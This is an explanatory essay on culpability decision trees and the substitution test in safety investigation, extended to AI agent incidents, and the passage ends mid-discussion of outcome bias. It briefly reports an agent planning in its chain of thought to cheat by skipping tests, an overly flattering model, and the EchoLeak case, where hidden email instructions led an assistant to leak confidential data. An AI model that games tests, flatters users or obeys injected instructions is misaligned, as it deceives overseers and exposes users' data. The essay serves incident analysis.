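# Culpability decision trees and the substitution test applied to AI agent incidents

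## Why do accident investigators grade culpability, and what counts as an AI agent incident?

A culpability decision tree is a short sequence of questions for deciding how much blame, if any, a person deserves for an unsafe act, meaning something the person did or did not do at the scene that contributed to an accident or near miss. Investigators and managers in aviation, rail and health care use these trees once they know roughly what happened, and they assess one unsafe act at a time. The psychologist James Reason devised the best-known tree. One of its branches is Neil Johnston's substitution test, the question of whether a comparable person in the same circumstances would have acted the same way. David Marx, an aircraft engineer with a law degree, instead sorts unsafe acts into human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior.

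Reason, Johnston and Marx all had people in mind. Language models now carry out long tasks on computers, and some of those tasks end in harm. An investigator then has to decide whether the fault lay in the model or in the situation around it. The substitution test is a thought experiment when applied to a person, because nobody can put a second pilot into the same cockpit on the same night. An investigator can run the test on a model by restarting the same system from the same point or putting another model in its place, though it isn't obvious how much this would reveal about the original failure.

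### Punishment, amnesty and just culture

Accident prevention depends on reports of near misses. The Leiden psychologist Patrick Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, argues that the causes of an accident are never a complete surprise, although their combination is. An organization that hears about its incidents therefore has a chance to find the causes before they combine. But the best witness to an error is often the person who made it, who has reasons not to report it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, lists the extra work of writing a report, the suspicion that management won't act on it, a natural wish to forget the incident and, above all, the fear of reprisals.

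Some authorities have been willing to punish any error. In *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), the English judge Lord Denning held that certain jobs demand so much skill, and put so much at risk, that one failure to meet the standard justifies dismissal. Reason replies that every pilot and control-room operator is fallible, so by this logic all of them should eventually be sacked. Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who helped to run aviation reporting schemes, warned that disciplining even one person who files a report could stop the flow of useful reports.

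Some evidence suggests that people report more when they are protected from punishment. British Airways told its crews that it would consider discipline only where no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken the same action or risk. According to Reason, the rate at which crews filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. In August 2001, Denmark changed its law to require the aviation authority to keep reports confidential and to bar prosecuting people on the basis of reports they had filed. It later told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), that reports of operational occurrences had risen by more than 75 percent.

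These figures support the modest claim that people report more under a regime that protects them, but neither isolates the effect of immunity. The Danish law also made it illegal not to report, which could account for much of the rise, and the British Airways figure is a before-and-after comparison within one airline. More reports also don't automatically mean fewer accidents. Reason cites a Swedish study of workplace injuries in which a new reporting scheme produced more suggestions from the workforce but no significant drop in the accident rate.

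Reason rejects a blanket amnesty because a small proportion of unsafe acts involve drugs, sabotage or reckless disregard of the rules, and excusing them would offend the workforce's sense of justice. Front-line staff usually know who habitually bends the rules, and seeing them get away with it every day harms morale and the standing of the disciplinary system.

Just culture is a compromise workplace policy that protects people who report errors but keeps sanctions for a small class of unacceptable acts. European aviation law contains a version of it, which Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, quotes in *Just culture*. Front-line staff are not punished for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

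Such a policy needs a line between the two classes of act, and untrained judgment draws that line badly. People who know the outcome tend to think it was foreseeable, and they blame other people's failures on character when they would blame their own on the situation. Hudson discusses both habits. A related mistake is to assume that a terrible outcome must have come from a terrible blunder. Reason points out in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that a fatal act is often a common slip made in a dangerous place. A fixed set of questions directs judgment toward what the person intended and what the circumstances allowed, and away from the number of deaths. Reason guesses from experience, without giving a count, that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts would be found blameless.

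### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The questions rely on a classification of failures by intention, which Reason illustrates with everyday examples. In slips and lapses, the plan is sound but the person's actions don't follow it. A slip is a failure of execution, such as switching on the kettle when you meant to switch on the toaster. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter. In a mistake, the person acts as planned but the plan is wrong for the goal, as when a family doctor sees a child with a fever during a flu epidemic, applies the rule that has worked all week, and misses meningitis.

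A violation is a departure, usually deliberate, from a rule or safe procedure by someone who does not want a bad outcome. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the everyday example of driving too fast. The driver intends to speed but not to crash. Someone who also intends the crash has committed sabotage, or something like it, which is a matter for the police.

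These distinctions would be useful even if nobody were ever disciplined, because the remedies differ. HSE warns that training does not eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen in familiar tasks that practiced people perform without much conscious attention. In one of its cases, an experienced tanker driver closed the valves after filling his vehicle, went to answer a telephone that had been ringing for five minutes, then came back and drove off with the hose still attached. About a tonne of flammable liquid escaped. The driver already knew how to disconnect a hose, so more training would not have helped. A device that stops a connected tanker from driving away would have prevented the spill, but the site had not fitted one.

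Training reduces mistakes, at least those caused by a lack of knowledge. For violations, it is more useful to find out why people break the rule. HSE describes a steel erector who fell 20 meters to his death. His employer had provided harnesses, but the structure had nothing to fix them to. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE also cites, 95 percent of the workforce thought they could not finish their work on time if they followed every rule. Disciplining each of those workers separately would not address the time pressure they reported.

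Real cases don't always fit one of the four headings. HSE notes that people often take a mistake for a violation when the worker never learned the proper procedure. The two can look identical from outside because they differ in what the person knew, which investigators have to reconstruct from interviews and circumstances.

### AI agents, and why two runs can differ

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or access to somebody's bank account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives writing research reports, making online purchases and developing software as typical tasks.

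The model at the center of an agent only takes in text, sometimes with images, and produces more text. The software around it, called the scaffolding, feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. The scaffolding combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) with the user's request and sends them to the model. The model writes a reply, which may contain a command such as "open this file". The scaffolding executes the command, adds the contents of the file to the text, and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of steps. A fault in the scaffolding can look like a fault in the model. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all of the error messages.

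Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while reasoning, before or between its actions. This text can be unusually useful to investigators. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. However, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators can treat it as evidence about the cause but not as proof.

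Agents can also act differently on the same input. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in the text. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most likely tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next draw, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. An agent that receives the same request twice may ask its user for permission to delete files the first time and delete them without asking the second time.

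This makes a single recorded run hard to interpret. An agent that deletes the wrong files in 1 percent of draws at a given step and one that does so in 99 percent could leave indistinguishable logs if both happened to delete them. Even the 1 percent rate adds up over a long task. Over fifty such steps, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, assuming for simplicity that the draws are independent. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of draws) so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

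### What counts as an incident

For the term "incident", Ezell and colleagues adopt the definition of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization. An AI incident is an event or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of certain kinds. The harm can be

- injury or damage to people's health,
- disruption of critical infrastructure,
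- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights,
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An agent incident is an event of this sort that involves an AI agent. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm. This is roughly what aviation calls a near miss, but it also covers dangerous conditions where nothing has yet gone wrong.

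*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made changes the user had not intended and left the machine unusable. This counts as harm to property, whether or not anyone was at fault. An incident can involve an agent that followed its instructions exactly or one that an attacker hijacked.

### Culpability as a diagnosis

For a person, culpability is the degree to which an unsafe act deserves blame. It isn't clear that a language model can deserve blame, but an investigator doesn't have to settle that question. The investigator can instead define an AI agent's culpability as the degree to which the failure comes from the model's own dispositions, its tendencies to act in certain ways, rather than from its circumstances. Ezell and colleagues are similarly cautious, using "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in what an agent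 outputs or does and explicitly not inferring a human-like mental state.

The failure that left the computer unusable could lie with the model, its instructions, its environment or the people who deployed it, and quite possibly with several of these at once. The model may tend to press on with risky changes where a more careful one would stop and ask. The user's request may have been so loose that it seemed to permit the changes. A tool may have returned a misleading message about the state of the machine. Or the person who set up the agent may have given it far more access than the job needed.

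Ezell and colleagues divide the causes somewhat differently. They count training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding as system factors, and the task, the tools and the information the agent meets along the way as contextual factors. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain and arise from the other two. That division suits their purpose, since developers control all the system factors. Judging culpability, however, requires separating the system prompt from the effects of training. An investigator can give the same system prompt to a different model and see what that model does, but can't hold the effects of training constant in the same way, because they are part of the model being replaced.

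The payoff from getting the diagnosis right is the same as with the tanker driver. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company's own hypothesis was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. No rewording of a user's request would have removed the cause. The following month xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a modification of the system prompt, so the repair was to change the prompt, and retraining the model would have been wasted effort. (Both systems were acting as chatbots here rather than as agents, but the reasoning carries over.)

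Sometimes the public record has too little detail to choose between explanations. Researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal a user's confidential data. The scaffolding had neither filtered out the malicious text nor caught the data on its way out, so better filters were an obvious fix whatever the model had done. Ezell and colleagues see two possible explanations for the model's behavior. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. If it failed to distinguish them, marking outside text more clearly might be enough. If it complied anyway, clearer marking would change little, and the developer would have to train the model to refuse.

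## How does James Reason's decision tree grade an unsafe act?

Reason's tree separates failures due mainly to the person who acted from those due to the procedures, training and supervision around them. The version in *Engineering a Safety Culture* has nine yes-or-no questions and nine possible outcomes, which range from sabotage to blameless error. An investigator needs at most six of the questions for any one act. The investigator grades each unsafe act separately, so two people in the same accident can receive very different grades.

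Reason's guiding principle is that the grade of an unsafe act should depend heavily on what the person intended. He took this from criminal law, where most crimes require a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, though he is mostly not concerned with crimes.

### The questions in order

The investigator first asks whether the person intended the action and, if so, the consequences. If they intended both, the tree classifies the act as sabotage, its most severe outcome, which Reason thinks an organization probably can't handle internally. Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations all continue to the next question.

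Next, the investigator asks whether the person was under the influence of alcohol or a drug known to impair performance and, if so, whether they took it because of a medical condition. If not, the outcome is "substance abuse without mitigation", which ranks just below sabotage. If so, it is "substance abuse with mitigation", and the degree of mitigation depends on local circumstances. Reason grades both severely because taking such a substance is usually voluntary.

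If no substance was involved, the investigator asks whether the person knowingly violated a safe operating procedure. The word "knowingly" matters because some shortcuts become so habitual that people take them without deciding to. If the violation was knowing, the investigator asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it was all of these, the outcome is a "possible reckless violation", and someone still has to decide whether the behavior was reckless in the legal sense. If the procedure was deficient, the outcome is a "system-induced violation". For example, if the steel erector in HSE's case had been ordered to clip on his harness, the order would have been unworkable because he had nothing to clip it to, and his violation would have been system-induced. Reason suggests that a "jury" of the person's peers could judge whether a procedure suited the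 situation.

If the person did not knowingly break a rule, the investigator applies the substitution test by asking whether a comparable person would have made the same error. If not, the investigator looks for deficiencies in training or selection, or for inexperience. The act is graded a "system-induced error", which Reason considers largely blameless, if any of these are found, and a "possible negligent error" if none are.

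Anyone who passes the substitution test has made a blameless error, and the only question left is whether they have a history of unsafe acts. A history doesn't make this error more culpable, but it suggests corrective training or counseling. Reason observes that some people are consistently more absentminded than others, which he says is unrelated to intelligence but unhelpful in a pilot. The Global Aviation Information Network's guide *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) adds that repeated errors can come from a badly designed task. Counseling would then leave the cause in place, so it makes sense to first check how often other people err on the same task.

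### Why a slip during a violation is worse

Nobody knowingly commits a slip or lapse, so for these errors Reason has the investigator apply the violations question to what the person was doing when the error occurred. If they were knowingly breaking a safe procedure, he grades the error more severely.

Suppose two mechanics each forget to tighten a bolt. The first was working through the task card when a colleague interrupted him. The second was working from memory because he couldn't be bothered to fetch the card. They made the same lapse, but the second had given up his most likely reminder. Reason argues that people should realize that violations make both errors and bad consequences more likely. The tree therefore classifies the second mechanic's act as a possible reckless violation, and he never reaches the substitution test, which would probably have excused the first mechanic.

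The blame here is for choosing to take on extra risk, which makes most sense when the broken rule was related to the error. Reason's wording doesn't require that connection, so a mechanic who forgot the bolt while breaking a rule about ear protection would get the same grade if the investigator applied the question literally.

Reason and Alan Hobbs later proposed a foresight test that works with the substitution test. As the Global Aviation Information Network describes it, the investigator asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognize as likely to increase the chance of a safety-critical error. Examples include clowning around, using equipment known to be substandard and becoming exhausted by working a double shift. If the answer is yes, the investigator still applies the substitution test, because the person may have had a good reason. In the 1997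 tree, a knowing violation bypasses the substitution test, although Reason drew a dotted arrow to show that a similar test should help in judging system-induced violations.

### The co-pilot near Nairobi and the technician at Clapham Junction

In 1975 a Boeing 747 was descending toward Nairobi when air traffic control gave the crew an instruction that included "seven five zero zero". The co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, which was about 300 feet below Nairobi's unusually high airfield. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, the crew saw the ground little more than 200 feet beneath them, and the captain reacted quickly enough to avoid a crash. It later emerged that the co-pilot had picked up a tapeworm on holiday in India and was dosing himself with unauthorized drugs whose side effects included drowsiness and nausea.

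The co-pilot did not intend to endanger the aircraft, so the question about substances decides his case, not the earlier ones about intention. Because he had a medical reason, Reason classifies the act as substance abuse with mitigation. Reason calls this kind of self-medication clearly reprehensible but less blameworthy than taking drugs for recreation.

The investigator can reach this verdict without asking whether the drugs caused the error. They may have, but the two figures sound alike, and an alert pilot could have confused them too. Without the drugs, the investigator would probably have applied the substitution test to the same mishearing, and the pilot might well have passed. An airline could defend the strict grade as a deterrent to flying on unauthorized medication, but the grade is a weak explanation of why the pilot misheard the number.

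The other case comes from the 1988 rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London. A technician contributed significantly to the disaster by miswiring a signal box. Reason says the technician's actions would not pass the substitution test. But the technician was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits because nobody had trained or supervised him adequately. The official inquiry found that the underlying problems lay with the system and that the technician was hardworking and highly motivated. His act counts as a system-induced error, for which Reason largely excuses him.

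Failing the substitution test isn't enough to establish blame, as the technician's case shows. His failure means only that he worked differently from a competent technician, and an investigator still has to find out why. He did so because his employer had neglected training. Negligence would come into question only if the investigator found no such explanation.

The near miss at Nairobi also gets a worse grade than the fatal crash at Clapham. This is possible because none of the nine questions is about how much harm resulted.

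### Where Reason draws the line

From most to least culpable, the outcomes are:

1. sabotage, malevolent damage or suicide
2. substance abuse without mitigation
3. substance abuse with mitigation
4. possible reckless violation
5. system-induced violation
6. possible negligent error
7. system-induced error
8. blameless error, with corrective training or counseling
9. blameless error

Reason thinks the most obvious place to draw a line is between the second and third categories. He considers the first two wholly unacceptable and would punish them very severely, perhaps through the courts. The categories from substance abuse with mitigation to possible negligent error are a grey area that requires careful judgment. The last three are blameless unless aggravating factors outside the tree are involved.

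Most of the cases people are likely to argue about fall in the grey area, where Reason's own remarks are not fully consistent. He puts possible reckless violations below his line, yet earlier in the same chapter he lists reckless non-compliance, alongside sabotage, among the acts that warrant sanctions. He also puts system-induced violations in the grey area, even though he says the problem there lies more with the system than with the individual. A manager can use the tree to identify which kind of difficult case they have, but they still have to decide what to do about it. In his foreword to the 2004 aviation guide, Reason says that organizations must negotiate the line first and then settle the grey cases one by one.

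The foreword also reports that aviation organizations that had started drawing the line were judging only around 10 percent of contributing actions culpable, which is close to Reason's earlier guess that 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Reason calls these "general indications" and names no organizations or counts. Even so, *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, by Cromie, reproduces a version of the tree for aircraft maintenance, used with permission from the airline Qantas, with "10%" and "90%" printed on it. This seems unwise, since it hints at the expected answer before investigators have looked at the case. The true share also depends on which acts people put through the tree. A manager who uses it only after a colleague has raised concerns should expect to find a larger share of acts culpable than one who uses it on every near miss.

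### How aviation and the NHS changed the tree

Aviation versions of the tree mostly keep Reason's structure and change the labels. In the Qantas version, a "possible negligent error" becomes a "possible error of judgement". Traficom keeps the sequence of questions but replaces "blameless error" with "unintentional mistake/error". It also offers the chart for a narrower purpose, to check whether misconduct that endangered safety might have been deliberate or grossly negligent.

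Hudson went further in a 2004 chart for the oil company Shell. It starts from normal compliance, distinguishes several types of violation by the person's reason for breaking the rule, and sets out responses from praise to dismissal. The chart also covers managers and supervisors. Reason's tree grades only the person who committed the unsafe act, so a manager who had tolerated a shortcut for years would appear, at most, as part of the "system". Hudson wants such managers coached as well.

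Britain's National Health Service (NHS) adapted the tree because hospitals commonly suspended clinicians while investigating what had gone wrong with a patient's care, in some cases when there was already evidence that the failures were systemic. Personnel Today cites a National Audit Office report which found that the NHS had excluded more than 1,000 full-time clinical staff from work between April 2001 and July 2002, at an estimated cost of £29 million. The National Patient Safety Agency responded with its Incident Decision Tree. *The Incident Decision Tree*, a paper by the tool's developers, Meadows, Baker and Butler, describes its purpose as helping managers decide whether suspension was essential or whether there were alternatives. The tool thus guided immediate decisions about staff, whereas Reason had graded culpability and declined to advise on sanctions.

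NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced the Incident Decision Tree in 2018. Its outcomes are again recommendations for action, without labels such as "negligent" and "reckless". Employers handle substance abuse under their own policy, and physical or mental illness usually leads to an occupational health referral, whether or not the person had taken a substance. The guide also omits the question about past unsafe acts, and its last step now covers mitigating circumstances.

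NHS England has since rearranged the questions again, in NHS England's *Being fair tool*. The three versions compare as follows.

| Step | Reason's tree (1997) | Just culture guide (2018) | Being fair tool (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended action and consequences | Deliberate harm | Substitution, with training, background and supervision |
| 2 | Substances and medical reasons | Health, including substance abuse | Foresight: workable protocols that reflect accepted practice |
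| 3 | Knowing violation of a sound procedure | Foresight: knowing departure from workable protocols in routine use | Recklessness, willful neglect or intended harm |
| 4 | Substitution, then training, selection and experience | Substitution, with training and supervision | Health, including substance use |
| 5 | History of unsafe acts | Mitigating circumstances | Mitigating circumstances |

The 2018 guide looks closely related to Reason's tree, but it applies the substitution test to a different group of people. One of its foresight questions is whether the person knowingly departed from protocol. If they did not, the manager stops there and is advised that singling them out is unlikely to be appropriate. Only people who knowingly departed from a workable protocol go on to the substitution test, whereas in Reason's tree the main route to the test is for people who did not knowingly break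 a rule.

This makes the guide more lenient than Reason's tree in two ways. A careless slip that none of the person's colleagues would have made could count as a "possible negligent error" in Reason's tree, but would not normally lead to individual action under the guide. Someone who knowingly broke a workable rule can also avoid individual action if their peers would have done the same. The second change seems sensible for workplaces under the kind of time pressure the Dutch railway workers reported.

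The current tool is the Being fair tool, which NHS England published on 9 May 2025. The Social Partnership Forum's *Creating just and learning culture* and AHCS's *NHS England launch "Being Fair" tool for fair responses to safety incidents* state that it replaces the guide. NHS England does not want managers to use it routinely. It applies only after a patient safety incident, when an investigation of the wider system has at least begun and has raised concerns about an individual. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team then use the tool together.

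They now begin with the substitution test. If comparable staff would have acted the same way, they return to investigating the system and continue with the tool only if they still suspect recklessness, willful neglect or malice. If comparable staff would have acted differently, they ask whether the person received the same training and proper supervision, and whether differences in background could explain what happened. The Clapham technician would be treated much the same as before, because his lack of training would come up at this first step.

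The Being fair tool might lead to a different result in the Nairobi case. If a nurse misheard a dose while taking unauthorized medication for an illness, Reason's tree would stop at the medication. Under the Being fair tool, the two assessors might agree that any nurse could have misheard the dose, and stop before reaching the questions about health. They would continue only if they thought working in that condition might itself have been reckless. Putting the substitution test first protects people from blame for ordinary errors, but makes it easier to miss something unusual about the individual.

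### Do different users reach the same verdict?

A fixed sequence of questions is supposed to make judgments more consistent. Meadows and colleagues describe initial findings that the Incident Decision Tree was "robust and adaptable" across health care settings, but their summary has no figures on agreement between users. No published study seems to have measured how often people reach the same outcome when they apply Reason's tree or one of the NHS tools to the same cases, so the available evidence is indirect.

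The largest relevant study uses Marx's three categories of honest error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short animated videos of safety incidents to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, journalists and patient representatives. Each session covered two of the seven videos. Participants classified the behaviors alone, before any discussion. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless behavior, at 67.4 percent.

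This is a poor result for the categories, but it isn't a direct test of a decision tree, because participants had definitions but no sequence of questions to work through. The researchers also excluded anyone who had served on a formal patient safety or just culture committee, who might well have done better. The "correct" answers came from a consensus among the researchers, informed by a pilot with 60 health professionals, so some mismatches may reflect cases with no clear answer. None of the videos showed a death, though, and real investigators often know that someone died, which could make their judgments even less consistent.

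Cromie reports a similar exercise with aircraft maintenance staff at one company. In one scenario, a junior technician called George uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, costing the company $200,000. Staff chose a penalty on a scale from no discipline to dismissal. The scenario also included further facts: the company stocked only one of the correct tools, it would not be free for an hour, and George had often seen senior colleagues use the wrong one. Cromie found that staff reasoned in line with just culture, but that the level of discipline they started from varied with their site, region, role and experience. He gives no figures for these differences. The differences matter for a decision tree because a user who starts out more punitive may also be quicker to call a procedure "workable" or a violation "knowing".

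Schuit and Scott (2021) interviewed ten pilots and seven airline managers for *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, and asked each to apply an adapted version of Reason's tree to an incident they had experienced or heard about. Everyone struggled except two managers who already knew a similar chart. Each person chose their own incident, so the exercise can't show whether they would have judged the same incident the same way.

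In a follow-up survey of 291 pilots and 41 managers, about three-quarters of each group thought a decision tree would be a good way to decide on culpability in their organization. Respondents also picked the three most important statements about such tools from a list of nine. Forty percent of managers but only 21 percent of pilots chose the statement that the tools are an objective way to look at events, while 39 percent of pilots and 25 percent of managers chose the statement that interpreting them is difficult and subjective. One pilot had explained in an interview that it is very hard to imagine the crew's frame of mind at the time, and easy to judge them in hindsight.

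## What does the substitution test ask, and how far can its answer be trusted?

Neil Johnston set out the substitution test in 1995, in a *Flight Deck* magazine article about whether blame and punishment help organizations manage risk. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason presents it as a sounder guide than dismissing people for a single serious failure, since the best people can make the worst errors. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. Would this substitute probably have acted differently, facing the same events and seeing them as the people involved saw them at the time? If not, Johnston held that blame would only hide faults in the system and fall on one of its victims.

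Seeing events as the people involved saw them excludes facts that emerged later. But if the substitute also shares their mistaken belief, the test becomes impossible to fail. The co-pilot near Nairobi misheard an instruction as 5,000 feet. Any pilot who believed that air traffic control had said 5,000 would have set the autopilot to 5,000, so an investigator who gives the substitute that belief learns nothing. The investigator learns more by starting with the radio call and considering whether another pilot would have misheard it. Johnston's wording, as Reason reports it, doesn't specify where to start, so the investigator has to choose.

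Reason would also ask the person's peers whether, in the same circumstances, they could be sure of not making the same error or a similar one. If they probably couldn't, he considers blame inappropriate. In his decision tree, he leaves the answer to a "jury" of peers but doesn't say how many should serve or how many must agree.

### Would, could, has and should

The decision tree also words the test differently. The jury considers whether a well-motivated, equally competent and comparably qualified person could make, or has already made, the same kind of error in very similar circumstances. The Global Aviation Information Network keeps only "could" in its summary of the tree, but in a worked example a few pages later it uses Johnston's "would" again and puts the question directly to the substitute. These versions can lead to opposite verdicts, even though they look like paraphrases.

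Take an invented example. A hospital stores two strengths of a drug side by side in nearly identical packaging, and on a busy night a nurse picks up the wrong vial. Suppose an investigator could somehow discover that 6 of 20 comparable nurses would have done the same. (Nobody can do this for people, though something like it is possible with AI agents.)

| Question | Answer in the invented example | Result |
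|---|---|---|
| Would a substitute probably have acted differently? | Yes, 14 of 20 | Fail |
| Could a comparable nurse have made the same error? | Yes, 6 of 20 | Pass |
| Has a comparable nurse made the same error? | Only past incidents can settle this | Depends on the records |
| Could you be sure that you would not have done it? | Few candid nurses could be | Probably a pass |
| Should the nurse have acted differently? | The count can't settle this | Undecided |

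Under the "could" wording, one nurse out of 20 would be enough for a pass, so the result depends on how many people the investigator considers. If each nurse independently had a 5 percent chance of making the error, the chance that at least one of 20 would make it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With 100 nurses it is over 99 percent. The "has" wording avoids speculation, but it relies on people reporting their errors. In a hospital that punishes errors, the nurse's colleagues may not have reported theirs, and the empty records would make her look worse.

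What someone should have done is a separate question from what their peers would have done. The 14 nurses who would have picked the right vial show that it was possible, but whether a nurse should check the label every time depends on how dangerous the drug is and what else she has to do. The Global Aviation Information Network's worked example separates the two questions. The investigator first establishes that an employee should have been aware of what he had done, then applies the substitution test. The test can still clear him, so a person can fall short of what they should have done without deserving blame.

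Neither "would" nor "could" handles rare slips well. If competent nurses pick up the wrong vial once in a thousand times, a substitute would almost certainly have picked up the right one on any particular night. An investigator who took Johnston's question literally would therefore condemn nearly every such slip, including the tanker driver's forgotten hose. An investigator who asked "could" instead would excuse nearly all of them, because every competent person slips occasionally. To tell a careless nurse from an unlucky one, the investigator would need to know whether she makes the slip more often than her peers do. Reason's question about a history of unsafe acts comes closest to this, but in his tree investigators ask it only about people who have already passed the substitution test.

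### Why a pass points to the situation

Suppose instead that 18 of the 20 nurses would have picked up the wrong vial. The error then barely distinguishes this nurse from the others. Dismissing her would achieve little, because her replacement would probably make the same error. Storing the two strengths in different places would protect patients whoever was on duty.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the reasoning more exact. Suppose the hospital initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the nurse is unusually careless. Let *q* be the share of ordinary nurses who would have made the same error. Learning that she made it multiplies the odds of carelessness by at most 1/*q*, and by that much only if a careless nurse would have been certain to make it.

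- If *q* is 90 percent, the hospital's 10 percent can rise to at most 11 percent.
- If *q* is 30 percent, as with 6 nurses out of 20, it can rise to at most 27 percent.
- If *q* is 1 percent, it can rise to at most 92 percent.

When most peers would have made the same error, it can't be strong evidence against the person. But an investigator who finds that peers would have acted differently still needs other evidence before calling someone careless. If ordinary nurses make a certain slip 1 percent of the time and careless nurses make it 2 percent of the time, seeing it once only doubles the odds that a nurse is careless. A hospital that initially put that chance at 10 percent would raise it to about 18 percent.

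"Situation" has a broad meaning here. *Punishing People or Learning* argues that what people do makes sense given their circumstances. Those circumstances include the tools, training and teammates that an organization provides, and the time pressure it creates. But peers also share professional habits and the ordinary limits of human memory. An investigator can't tell from a pass which of these caused the error, so the hospital would still have to find out whether it was the packaging, the workload or something else.

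The result also depends on who counts as comparable. Reason seems to assume a properly trained substitute, and the technician at Clapham Junction fails the test only under that assumption. A substitute who was also largely self-taught might have wired the signal box just as badly, in which case the technician would have passed.

### When a whole trade shares a bad practice

If everyone in a trade takes the same shortcut, everyone in it passes the substitution test. George, the junior technician in Cromie's scenario, had often seen senior colleagues use the wrong tool. If those colleagues judged him, they would presumably clear him, and their verdict would also excuse their own use of the wrong tool.

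A defender of the test can reply that this is the right result, because punishing George would leave the practice in place and teach everyone else to hide it. Hudson's chart for Shell, which the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces, has a category for such violations, explained as everyone doing it this way. The recommended response includes active coaching at all levels for people who have condoned the violation. This moves attention from one technician to the supervisors who watched him and the managers who bought only one of the correct tools.

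The jury's reply is a good reason not to single George out, but it doesn't make the practice acceptable. If the investigation ends there and nobody changes the practice, another technician will damage another part.

It is weaker still where the situation consists mainly of the peers' own choices. If a maintenance crew all drink before the night shift, without pressure from their employer, each member does what the others would do, but calling this a fault in the system seems hard to justify. In Reason's tree, the crew would never reach the substitution test, because the investigator asks about alcohol first. An organization that begins with the substitution test needs some other safeguard, which is presumably why NHS assessors can continue the assessment after a pass if they suspect recklessness.

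English courts have dealt with a similar problem when judging employers. According to XpertHR's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd*, a summary of a 1968 case, an employer who follows a recognized practice meets the standard of a reasonable and prudent employer unless the practice is "clearly bad". Employers must also keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. A jury of peers could adopt this exception by deciding separately whether they would have acted the same way and whether the practice was clearly bad. The second decision probably needs someone from outside the trade, since people who follow a bad practice every day may no longer notice that it is bad.

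### Can peers predict what they would do?

Members of a peer jury sit in a quiet room and predict what they would have done in a situation that may have been frightening, confusing or rushed, without observing a substitute in it. The best-known evidence that such predictions can be badly wrong comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment at Yale, published in 1963.

Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with a study of memory. Each had to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer and increase the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and he soon stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Before the experiment, Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students and asked how many of 100 participants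 would continue to the end. Their average answer was about 1, and the highest was 3. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men, or 65 percent, continued to 450 volts.

Milgram later asked 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults what they themselves would do, which is closer to Reason's question. None of them knew the results, and all said they would stop before the end.

If these people had served as the jury in a substitution test, they would have wrongly concluded that almost nobody else would have gone to 450 volts, when most participants did. But the experiment dealt with pressure from an authority, which is very different from picking up the wrong vial, and some participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real. A nurse who has worked hundreds of night shifts probably also knows more about her own likely behavior than Milgram's respondents knew about theirs. The worry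 is greatest for rare emergencies and pressure from superiors, where few jurors have experience to draw on.

The experiment also illustrates the gap between "would" and "should". Even with perfect forecasts, the 26 men would pass a test based on what most people do, but many readers of Milgram's results think the men should have refused to continue. Passing the test shows that their obedience was ordinary and leaves open whether it was right.

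### What happens when reviewers know the outcome?

Unlike the Milgram respondents, jurors usually know the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured how much difference such knowledge can make. They took 21 cases in which anesthesia had injured a patient, either temporarily or permanently, and wrote a second version of each with only the severity of the injury switched. They then asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

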